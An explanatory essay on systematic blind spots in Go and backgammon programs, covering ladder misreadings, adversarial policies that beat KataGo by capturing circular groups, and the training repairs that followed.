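The Economist reported that AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, took longer than expected to learn ladders. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *ELF OpenGo*, using Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. They collected 100 games with ladders from an online server where an early version of the program had played. From each game they took the position that decided the ladder and rotated and reflected it to make eight versions. They then tested networks from different stages of a new training run on these positions.

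Ladder mistakes generally became less common while the training step size stayed constant, increased after each reduction in step size, and then declined again. Even networks from late in training made them with 1,600 rollouts per move, where a rollout is a visit to the search tree, not a game played to the end. Increasing the search to 6,400 rollouts reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them.

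The program was still extremely strong. The early version won all 20 games against four top professionals, and the final network beat that version 60% of the time. In some of the games against professionals, the early version's estimate of its own chances dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues took as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not keep their advantage in those games.

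Tian and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks memorise particular ladders instead of learning a general rule. Facebook AI thought each extra length of ladder probably required extra training. That would fit the fluctuating results, but an overall error rate combines short and long ladders, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

The number of visits also mattered in practice. In the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a user tested the old and new networks on a ladder from a professional game, where running would lose. The old network still favored running after a few thousand visits. The new one did not, but it briefly favored running earlier in the search, and the user warned that a search of around 1,600 visits might stop at that moment.

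### When a stronger network makes a new mistake

Xela gave seven Leela Zero networks 2,000 visits each on two versions of the corner position. In the first version, the ladder works and G4 is the only good move. In the second, Black has stones at Q16 and R17, so the ladder fails and G4 is a mistake. The table shows the probability each network's policy gave G4 before any search, and what happened when the ladder was broken.

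| Network | Blocks | G4 when the ladder works | G4 when it fails | Visits to G4 when it fails | Move chosen when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (mistake) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (mistake) |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (mistake) |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

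The three networks with 10 to 20 blocks failed, although weaker ones succeeded. Only the 40-block network's policy clearly distinguished the two positions. The others gave G4 about the same probability whether or not the ladder worked, so they depended on the search to find the difference. With networks 57 and 91, the search went far enough to find it.

Network 116 did not, because its policy had become more selective. After White's G4, the policy gave Black's running move only 6%, behind two moves elsewhere on the board. The search visited the running move 34 times and followed the chase part of the way up the board. The value output there still gave White a 79% chance of winning, although the ladder was broken, so the search stopped exploring the line.

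Network 45, the weakest, succeeded on one board by choosing C3, but that means little because it also chose C3 on the other, where only G4 was right. Even when xela let it run for a million visits there, C3 received 967,909 of them and G4 only 13,831.

The test uses only one pair of boards. The larger networks had also trained on more games, so the test cannot show whether size or training made the difference. Uberdude, another player in the thread, remembered that Leela Zero in that period tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as failing. The 15-block network's 93% for G4 fits that recollection.

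Uberdude also doubted that the 40-block network read ladders, because it might only have learned that a black stone in the upper right usually helps Black escape. Uberdude suggested moving the stone one step at a time to see whether the network's output changed when the stone no longer broke the ladder. The later study used 50 pairs of boards with breakers in various places, and its results suggest that the network does more than recognise a familiar corner.

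But the network could still miss a ladder breaker in an unusual place. A user called ez4u took the position with the working ladder and, after White's G4, had Black play P15, which was in the ladder's path and threatened to let Black run. Network 266, a later version, favored replying at Q14, which does not repair the ladder. In 1.3 million visits after that reply, it tested Black's running move three times. Once ez4u played the running move on the board, the network detected the problem within 2,000 visits.

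A 15-block KataGo network needed only 252 visits on the same test. It was much smaller than Leela Zero's network but had information about ladders that Leela Zero's lacked.

### KataGo's ladder inputs

The original AlphaGo also gave its network information about ladders. A user called dfan explained in MikeKyle's thread that DeepMind removed this information from AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could reach the top without human-designed features. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo followed AlphaGo Zero's example.

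KataGo brought ladder inputs back. Wu lists 18 yes-or-no inputs for each intersection, four of which concern ladders. Three mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder now, could have captured one turn ago, or could have captured two turns ago. The fourth marks moves that would catch an opposing chain in a ladder. Ordinary code works out the ladder and passes the result to the network, so the long serial calculation takes place outside the network at every position the search evaluates.

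Wu also trained a version without any Go-specific features, which cover liberties and safe territory as well as ladders. After the same amount of self-play, it was 161 Elo points weaker than the full version and would be expected to win about 28% of games against it. The full version needed only about two-thirds as much training to reach the same strength. Because all these features were removed together, the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the ladder inputs.

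As far as Wu could tell, the program with ladder inputs never misplayed common ladders and was good at evaluating tactics that depend on them. Giving the network liberty counts helped with large groups but made little difference to ladders, which start with small chains that are easy to count. According to Wu, the hard part is recognising that a distant stone across empty space might matter.

Wu found that the inputs also made the program worse at a rare kind of position, in which a player should chase a broken ladder across the board because the forced moves help to kill another group on the far side. Lee Sedol once played a famous game of this kind. When the inputs show that a ladder is broken, the program searches the chase less. Wu accepted the weaker play in these positions because ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times more common.

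### A ladder breaker hidden several moves ahead

A 2021 forum post, Sunshower's *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, shows a limit of the inputs with a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network recommended a losing move even after more than 500,000 visits, because it predicted that a later ladder would work. An older KataGo network, from the end of the previous training run, handled the same ladder correctly. Sunshower had waited about half a year to see whether further training would fix the error, but it had not.

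Wu replied that the program was misreading a deep tactic that breaks the ladder, and that this was "not exactly a blind spot". The position was only a possible training example. The network's inputs describe ladders on the board it is evaluating, but this ladder had not started when KataGo chose its move, so the search had to reach the ladder and then find the tactic that broke it. If that tactic began with a quiet move that the policy rated poorly, the inputs could not help much.

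Scanning the diagonals would also miss such a tactic, because no breaking stone is on the board yet. In a plain ladder, the stones already on the board determine the result, and a short calculation or an input feature can provide it. A complex ladder requires a search over real choices by both players. Failure on a complex ladder is weaker evidence of a blind spot, because a program can misread any deep tactic and one position does not establish a class of errors. Such a failure is also harder to prevent with a simple feature.

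### Networks in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks often use Transformer blocks, which let every intersection draw information from every other in a single step. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared two ten-block networks on 19×19 Go. One had only convolutional blocks, and the other had Transformer blocks in place of three of them. Both learned from a million games by strong human players, not from self-play.

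To test what the networks knew about ladders, Ju and colleagues froze them and trained a small extra output to predict whether the defender would escape. They tested it on 166,500 ladders it had not seen, from a collection with equal numbers of escapes and captures. The convolutional network got 59.15% right, and the one with Transformer blocks got 80.01%. Unsure answers counted as wrong, so the first score does not mean the network was barely better than chance.

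Ten convolutional blocks can carry information 20 intersections, enough to cross the board, so distance alone does not explain the lower score. Passing information through many layers may still be harder to learn than accessing it directly. Even with Transformer blocks, the network missed about one ladder in five. These were small networks without search, so a full-strength program would probably do better.

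The strongest programs have moved in the same direction. According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support Transformer networks came out in July 2026, and KataGo began using them for self-play the following month. The strongest network there is now a Transformer. But the site's ratings measure overall strength, and a very strong program can still misread ladders, as ELF OpenGo did. If a network receives the answer to each plain ladder as an input, its success on those ladders is little evidence that it could work them out itself. A direct test would be to train the same modern network with and without the inputs, then compare the two on plain and complex ladders.

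## Circular groups in Go and opponents trained to find weaknesses

Players discovered the ladder problem, and most of the errors in backgammon, by studying individual games. In 2022, researchers automated the search for such errors by training a program solely to beat KataGo (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The program learned to win by capturing groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo rates these groups as safe until it is too late to save them.

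### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo while keeping KataGo's weights fixed. They call this procedure victim-play, in contrast to self-play, where both sides improve together. The attacker trained only on positions where it was its own turn, because it had to exploit KataGo's moves, not imitate them.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. It played by the normal rules of Go, and training rewarded it for winning, whatever the margin.

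The attacker's search differed from KataGo's in how it predicted the opponent's replies. In self-play, a program can use its own policy for this, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The attacker's policy would have predicted KataGo's replies badly, so whenever the search reached KataGo's turn, it drew a move at random according to the probabilities in KataGo's policy output. On its own turns, the attacker used the normal search rule and its own network.

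This method predicts how KataGo would play without search. Running KataGo's full search at each of those turns would give a more exact prediction, but it would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the attacker lost, and in four of them it missed a chance to capture the ring. In some of these cases, the attacker had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend.

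The attacker started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full KataGo, so it first played an early, weak version without search. When it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. Once it could beat the newest version, KataGo's search was increased in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, and the attacker had to win three-quarters of its games before each increase.

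Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network they attacked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later revised KataGo's total upwards, which lowers the share to 10%. The attacker needed only about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but many of its games took a lot of computation because KataGo was searching deeply.

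An earlier attacker had found a different weakness with only 0.13% of KataGo's computation. It secured one corner, left a few stones in KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo, playing without search, also passed, ending the game. Under the computer scoring rules, the stray stones still counted, so KataGo got no points for the empty area around them. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), an article from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, reports that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, since human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass early, and trained the attacker that discovered the ring.

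### How KataGo loses a ring

In one typical game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, meaning Black could capture it whenever necessary.

Black's stones gradually surrounded the small group and joined up behind it, forming a ring. Starting at move 74, White built a second, wider enclosure around the ring over more than a hundred moves, while KataGo often played elsewhere. Until move 189, Black could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found such a move. KataGo did not, and after White's next move the ring could not escape.

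KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of such a game. It then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### Results with more search

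The attacker used 600 visits per move in all these matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is superhuman above 128 visits. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With 50 games, the 72% figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the drop from 82% could be chance, but the drop from 97% is too large for that. Search therefore helps, though far less than against ordinary opponents.

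### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without further training, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero with 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, which must have made the trap harder to set.

Even these low win rates are remarkable for such a weak player. In a forum discussion with KataGo's developer, Wu, one of the researchers calculated that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would be among the best 250 players in the world. Wu had checked test positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three badly misjudged rings. The attacker therefore probably won so rarely because it had trouble steering these programs into a ring, not because they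 evaluated rings correctly.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method from the attacker's game records and then played without computer help:

1. Pelrine places a small group and lets the program surround it.
2. Pelrine surrounds the resulting ring from outside.
3. Pelrine makes the capture certain before the program defends.
4. Throughout, Pelrine keeps enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

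Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. Pelrine won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method against three more strong programs, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

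The attacker queried KataGo's network throughout its own training. Someone in the forum discussion objected that this was like beating the chess champion Magnus Carlsen after consulting a perfect simulation of him millions of times. Pelrine won without ever consulting the network, which largely answers that objection. A player needs only a description of the method to exploit the weakness, not the extensive access to KataGo that was required to find it.

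### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu suggested that the network has learned a way of counting liberties that works on nearly every chain but fails on a large ring. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so a natural way to count a long chain's liberties is to move along it stone by stone, adding each stone's liberties to a running total.

Suppose that a chain is a straight line of stones, and that each liberty belongs to just one stone. Let lᵢ be the number belonging to stone i. Stone i sends the following totals to its two neighbours:

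- to the right: Rᵢ = lᵢ + Rᵢ₋₁
- to the left: Lᵢ = lᵢ + Lᵢ₊₁

The chain's total, computed at each stone, is then Rᵢ₋₁ + lᵢ + Lᵢ₊₁. The two end stones receive nothing from outside the chain, so the running totals stop growing once they have travelled its full length, and the result is correct at every stone.

A ring has no ends, so messages passed along it keep circulating. If the ring has 20 stones and 8 liberties, each message goes around twice in 40 layers, and every liberty is counted twice. Messages travel in both directions, which doubles the count again, so the total at each stone is about 32 instead of 8. A chain with 32 liberties would be safe in almost any fight.

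This is a simplified account, and a trained network need not do exact arithmetic. To count correctly, it would also have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu compared failing to do this to a common programming mistake, in which code that follows connections works on branching structures but keeps circling when it meets a loop. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

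KataGo's inputs mark chains with one, two or three liberties, but the network has to estimate larger counts itself. A ring may already be impossible to save while it still has more than three liberties.

Wu estimated that large rings that nothing else makes safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. At 0.1%, KataGo's 57 million training games would have included about 57,000 with such a ring, though the true number was probably much lower. Either way, training depends on their share of the data. A better counting method would use some of the network's capacity on every position but improve its predictions in very few games.

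Self-play may also have hidden the error, as it can when both sides wrongly treat a ladder as working. If both sides rate a ring as safe, neither has much reason to attack or defend it, so it usually survives.

### Evidence for the explanation

Another person in the discussion doubted that miscounting could fully explain the error, because KataGo correctly solves other problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. Wu replied that the error depends on the ring itself. In many of these positions, the error disappears when the board is edited to break the ring but keep the group in the middle surrounded. Whether most of the liberties lie inside or outside the ring has no consistent effect.

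Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples together caused the error, even if some details of the explanation were wrong. Wu had no direct evidence that the network counts liberties in this way.

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo's network on pairs of boards that differed by only one or two stones, where one board had a complete ring and the other did not. The change hardly affected the score, the best move or which groups would survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

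The network's activations were similar for both boards up to layer 25. At layer 26, two or three of its 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels differed in several pairs, though less strongly where the ring was safe anyway, but did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken on both boards. A version of KataGo with some training on ring positions also differed from the older version most clearly in these channels.

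This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself, but it does not show what the channels compute. They could carry a liberty count or an earlier judgement that the group is safe. Wang and colleagues warn that the error may not start at layer 26. A more direct test would add liberties to a ring one at a time and check whether any internal number rises as if several had been added each time.

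### Networks that do not pass messages between neighbours

If local message-passing were the whole cause, a network without that restriction should judge rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues tested this by using self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer, which has Transformer blocks instead of convolutional ones. They estimate that with 32,768 visits, the program plays at the level of the best humans.

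Even with 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to an attacker given extra training against it. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer. It misjudged circular groups even on an 11×11 board, where distances are short. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution is not the cause and named self-play as a likely remaining candidate.

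The weakness does not require self-play, though. Ju and colleagues also tested their two networks, which were trained on human games, against the attacker. Each network played 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.44% of games, and against the network with Transformer blocks in 23.91%.

The kind of network can affect how often the attack works, but the error can occur without convolution or self-play. The most plausible common factor is a shortage of examples, since large rings are rare in both human games and self-play. Training puts little pressure on even a transformer to learn an exact method for positions that hardly ever appear. This fits Wu's broader idea of a simple shortcut better than the specific mechanism of passing totals between neighbours. Wu had said before these tests that a transformer might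 or might not do better.

The comparison is imperfect because the vision transformer was trained with only about 3% as much computation as the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might solve the problem.

### How much the horizon matters

The attack unfolds over more than a hundred moves, but KataGo can still save the ring until shortly before the end, so most of its moves along the way do not lose the game. The relevant horizon is the number of moves between the last chance to save the ring and its capture, not the length of the whole attack.

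Wang and colleagues measured that distance in two sets of 25 games. It averaged 6.4 moves when KataGo used 1,600 visits and 8.4 when KataGo used ten million. In six of the 1,600-visit games, the distance was only three moves. KataGo still chose a losing move in all six when they raised its search to 5,000 visits. With 500,000 visits it chose correctly in five, and it needed more than a million for the sixth.

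The paired boards are even stronger evidence that a long horizon did not cause the misjudgement. Both boards in a pair have practically the same best moves and the same outcome, so the horizon is the same, but KataGo's evaluation changes when the ring closes.

The further away the capture is, the more search KataGo needs to correct the error. Its search relies on the same network, which rates the ring as safe in nearly every position before the capture. A defensive move therefore seems to gain nothing, and the opponent's capturing moves seem unpromising, so neither gets many visits. The search has to get close to the capture before the values change. With 14 plausible moves per turn, there are about 38,000 sequences of four moves but 1.5 billion sequences of eight. A tree search does not try them all, and when the values and policy are wrong, it can miss the few that matter.

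The attacker's training also fits this account. About 40% of the way through, it was already beating a version of KataGo that used no search by capturing large groups, only some of which were rings. KataGo could usually have saved these groups as late as the move before the capture, and with 4,096 visits it won nearly every game. The attacker began to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits only after it had learned to make the capture unavoidable several moves in advance.

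More search cannot always make up for the difference. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move every time. Because the positions all came from lost games, the result does not measure how often KataGo fails on circular groups in general.

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which the horizon probably does matter. Black has several separate groups and can always win by joining them, if it answers every attempt to cut them apart. One missed reply loses the game. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Rarity may contribute here too, since the position looks nothing like a normal game. But Black also has to get a long series of easy moves right, whereas in the ring games a single defensive move would often have been enough.

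### What a deliberate attack can show

The attacker looks for the worst positions it can find, so its 97% win rate does not measure how often KataGo makes this mistake against ordinary opponents. Suppose that one game in 1,000 contains a dangerous ring, and that KataGo loses all of these games when it would otherwise have won half. Its overall score against an equal opponent would fall from 50% to 49.95%, a drop of less than one Elo point. If the opponent misjudged rings too, that loss could disappear.

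KataGo's rating is therefore an accurate summary of its ordinary strength, despite the attack. The network also misjudges a ring when a person sets one up on the board, and several independently trained programs do the same, so the attacker did not create the error. It counts as a blind spot because it consistently favours the ring's owner.

The objection would be stronger if the positions were so difficult that any player would fail. Tseng and colleagues propose a test in which a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. If that person would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program, without the benefit of hindsight, the program is not "human-robust". KataGo fails this test because an amateur asked to move at the right moment would capture the small group inside the ring.

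The attack uses only legal moves and begins on an empty board, and KataGo could in principle avoid being drawn in at any point. Backgammon players had exploited GNU Backgammon in much the same way in 2005, by leaving blots until it sent back too many checkers. Those players already suspected where the program was weak, whereas Wang's group discovered the ring weakness only after their attacker had learned to exploit it.

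## Adding the missing positions to training

Developers who know which positions a network misjudges can train it on more of them, give it better target values, add inputs, or use a separate network for those positions. GNU Backgammon's developers tried all four. The later repairs to KataGo mostly changed the starting positions of self-play games, and researchers then trained new attackers to test whether the repairs worked.

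### Separate networks for separate positions

GNU Backgammon's original network learned from its own one-step targets and reached a rating of about 1630 on the server FIBS, where new players start at 1500. Johansen recalled that one of Heled's first experiments was to use a separate network for backgames and priming battles. In principle this removes the problem of rarity, because that network trains only on those positions, however rare they are overall.

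The new network was hard to train, and its values did not match those of the main network. Whenever one legal play led into a backgame and another stayed out of it, the program had to compare values from two networks. If one network's values were 0.1 points too high relative to the other's, the program would wrongly enter or avoid backgames. Johansen thought the split created more problems than it solved, and Heled dropped it.

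The program already had this problem with races. It sometimes kept contact when it was ahead and should have run for home. In some races it also left checkers outside the home board, because the race network gave those positions higher values than the program's bearoff table gave the positions that followed.

A later split, which Heled made in late 2001, worked better. It gave a separate network to "crashed" positions, in which a player has run out of waiting moves and has had to break up a good structure. Johansen considered this the program's great leap forward, although the program still played crashed positions badly. It improved in ordinary contact positions, which made up 79% of its evaluations in online games, against 8% for crashed ones. Johansen suggested that the gain came because the main network could now use all its capacity on ordinary positions. But Johansen did not know exactly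 how Heled had trained the new networks, so better training data could also explain it.

The mismatch between networks did less harm this time because a game seldom goes from contact to crashed and back. Backgames are harder to separate from other positions, since a player can enter and leave one several times in a game. Even the successful split left some jumps in value at the boundaries. Michel (2015) suggested in *Confused* that training the networks on slightly overlapping sets of positions would reduce these jumps.

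### New inputs and better targets

The race network improved when Heled added 14 inputs for the number of checkers borne off and trained it on one-sided rollouts, which play out each player's bearoff separately. Neither side can hit or block in a race, so a program can play it nearly perfectly and the rollout values contain few mistakes. Heled had always expected neural networks to be suited to races because races are much simpler than contact positions, though some people on the mailing list had disagreed.

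Contact positions have no comparable source of reliable values, and new inputs did not help there. A user had complained about a position where GNU Backgammon, searching two plies ahead, gave a player considering a redouble a 67% chance of winning. In *Training of the crashed neural net. What would help?*, Heled (2004) agreed that the evaluation was wrong and reported a rollout result of 82%. But Heled could produce any number of misjudged positions like this one, and thought a real improvement had to cover the whole range of positions a network handles.

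Heled had already added several inputs that seemed certain to help the network recognise particular features, but they brought no improvement. Another option was to use a separate network for each of the 14 × 14 combinations of checkers borne off by the two players, but training and storing 196 networks would be a lot of work for an unknown gain.

This standard suits a program that has to win ordinary matches, but even a perfect repair for backgames would barely improve the measured result, because they contribute so little to the average. A player who wants to analyse a backgame, or whose opponent is steering for one, needs a program that evaluates backgames correctly.

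### A few hundred prime positions

Michel later fixed the misjudgments in one such class of positions, where a player has to roll a prime home from outside the home board to trap one or two checkers. In a 2019 discussion, Chow recalled that people had tried training networks on such positions before, including "snakes", where the prime has to travel a long way. He remembered that this seemed to make the networks worse at other positions.

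Michel replied that the training set for version 1 of GNU Backgammon included a few hundred positions of this kind, and that these made "a substantial difference with no obvious degradation" on more standard positions. Michel started from positions with a fairly likely formation further forward and six to ten more checkers still far from home, rather than from pure snakes.

The 2015 message describes how Michel collected the positions:

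1. Michel modified the program to record every position it evaluated, then played both sides by hand.
2. At each turn, Michel asked the program for its preferred plays at 0-ply, which made it evaluate and record the position after every legal play.
3. Michel selected the program's top few choices and added others if those did not look right.
4. Michel had the program evaluate the selected plays again, so they now appeared in the record twice.
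5. Every position that appeared twice went into the training set, with a rollout result as its target.

Michel said in 2019 that there were usually two or three plays from the old network and two or three chosen by hand, and that the two lists often did not overlap. Self-play would have followed only the network's choices. The new data contained both the plays it preferred and plausible plays it would have rejected, so training could correct how the network ranked them. Michel said the work was tedious but hardly required expert knowledge.

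The targets were still rollouts of GNU Backgammon's own play, including its mistakes. The hand-picked plays could improve the program's choice at each turn and therefore its rollouts, but Michel did not describe repeating the process with the new network.

Neither Chow nor Michel gave measurements, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Michel's only example was Chow's double-hit position, and Michel acknowledged that one example proves nothing. The training and benchmark positions also got new rollout values around this time, which could have hidden a small loss elsewhere. Both accounts could be correct, because a few hundred fairly natural positions may disturb the rest of a network much less than a large set of extreme ones.

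Michel said that adding more positions should not hurt, but that it would take a lot of them. Michel also thought that removing very unlikely positions might help. That could improve average play, but it could also remove the only examples of a rare class.

### Training KataGo on one problem

In 2019 Wu tried a much more concentrated fix, aimed at a single Go problem, and described it on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. The problem is number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, and many players consider it the hardest ever composed. It involves very unusual shapes, races to capture between huge groups, and early choices whose effects may appear 100 moves later. As far as Wu knew, every earlier program had failed on it almost completely.

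Wu continued self-play training of KataGo's strongest network for a week on 28 GPUs. About 70% of the games started from positions in the problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games, which kept the network good at normal play. The split was even at first, but Wu raised the problem's share, partly because its games started with many stones already on the board and were shorter, so they produced less than half of the training data.

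About one in six of the problem games began from the original position, and the rest began partway through variations from human solutions and KataGo's own preferred lines. Because variations branch, choosing uniformly among these positions would have produced mostly late ones. If every position had two continuations, for example, about half of all positions would be at the last turn. Wu therefore gave later positions less weight, so that each stage of the problem came up about equally often.

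KataGo received no human evaluations or recommended moves for these positions, so it had to find the moves itself, and its training targets came from the games it played. Because the aim of the problem is the best possible score, Wu set the komi, the points given to White as compensation for moving second, to make each starting position roughly even by KataGo's current estimate. A difference of one or two points could then decide the game.

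KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days of training. It also became sensitive to differences of a single liberty in the main fights. The best known human line ended in a three-point win for Black, but KataGo found new moves that it evaluated as winning for White by one or two points.

Some errors remained. In a few variations, KataGo's estimate was far from the value it reached after playing the line out, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a user called Friday9i later trained a larger network on the problem for almost a year. That network and related ones contributed to further discoveries, so a week of training had left more to find.

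KataGo therefore learned despite the long horizon and strange shapes. But the run does not show that it could have found the right lines by itself, because most games started inside variations that people or earlier versions had already explored. Wu did not know whether a program trained only from the original position would explore enough. The run made KataGo good at one problem, and Wu left open whether a more general remedy existed for large fights and unusual shapes.

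The 30% of ordinary games may have mattered a great deal. In 2023 KataGo's developers released a network trained for months only on 9×9 boards. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, its training games started from many different positions, and it became much stronger than the main networks on 9×9. The developers warned that it would have forgotten how to evaluate other board sizes.

### Circular groups in ordinary self-play

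KataGo's main training run had to fix the network's blind spot without harming its general play. In December 2022, after the attack on circular groups, Wu set 0.08% of self-play games to start from positions with such groups already on the board. Players contributed more configurations, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

After two months, Wu reported that many of the network's move choices and values had changed dramatically. The predictions were still improving with each new network, though some types of ring seemed harder to learn. Wu took the quick change as evidence that rings had previously occurred in far less than a few tenths of a percent of games.

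The earlier backgammon example helps explain why so small a share can matter. In that example, a class with two positions in a million added 0.000002 to the loss, while all the others added about 0.0025. At 0.3% of the data, the same class would add 0.003, more than all the others together. KataGo's values and full loss work differently, but the increase in weight is just as large.

The new networks defended well against the original attacker. The researchers then retrained that attacker to beat a KataGo network from May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, their website about the attack. The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

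### Three defences and new attackers

Tseng and colleagues used the same method as the original attack to test whether more training of this kind, or a different kind of network, would also stop new attackers.

The table shows how often the new attackers won. Because each had a different amount of training, the results don't rank the defences exactly.

| Network under attack | Attack | Network's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
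|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Circular group with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Long circular group | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Long circular group | 4,096 | 4% |
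| Vision transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

**Seeded positions.** By December 2023, KataGo had trained on more than twice as many ring games as it had by May, and it never lost to the original attacker. Further training changed the attacker's strategy only slightly but raised its win rate from zero to as much as 92%, using about 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. KataGo still lost 65% of games when it used 4,096 visits per move.

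Another attacker started from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings, and it found a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one in return, but the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then survives. This "gift attack" took about 6% as much computation as the KataGo network it defeated, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

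KataGo trained under the superko rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. Giving a network the relevant fact as an input therefore does not guarantee that it will use the fact correctly. Tseng and colleagues also point out that the gift would have gained nothing even without superko.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that made larger, more oblong rings, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The undefended KataGo had lost 72% of games even at ten million visits, so the extra training probably made the attack harder, but it did not remove the weakness. A human expert could also carry out the attacks.

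Tseng and colleagues also started again from a KataGo network with no special training against rings. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved network. During the defence stage, the network played 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the attacker and the rest against itself. Attacks therefore made up a much larger share of training than in KataGo's main run, and the method required no hand-made positions.

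At 256 visits, each new network won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. With at least 16 visits, it also usually beat all the earlier attackers, though it seldom won every game against any of them. The final attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the final network, still won 42% of games against that network at 65,536 visits.

The final attacker also beat three intermediate networks that had looked more secure because the attackers trained against them did poorly. It won even when those networks searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training, not that the networks were safer. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a network has no blind spot.

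Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It learned to leave many of its stones one move from capture while forming a long ring around them. It used less than 5% of the network's training computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4% and stopped improving, whereas the undefended network had lost 97% of games at that setting. Another new attacker also failed when the network searched deeply. The defence therefore helped, especially when combined with more search.

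The third defence used a different kind of network, a vision transformer, but it still misjudged rings. Training it took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 processor, and it won two of three games against Go professionals. The attacker trained against it tended to build small groups inside the ring and leave little open space on the board.

Ju and colleagues' mixed network lost to the original attacker much less often than their purely convolutional one did. But that attacker had trained against KataGo, and they did not train a new one against their own network. The lower loss rate therefore shows only that this attack transfers less well to the mixed network. A retrained attacker might still beat it, as happened with KataGo's seeded networks, which resisted the original attacker until Tseng and colleagues retrained it.

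### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers said in 2025 that training on particular blind spots had continued after the study, and that a strong network trained privately in 2024 might lack the latest fixes. They also warned that a small network released in September 2025, though good at beating strong programs, might play badly when behind or in unfamiliar situations. Training mainly to win games against superhuman programs could therefore have made it stronger in matches but less reliable for analysis.

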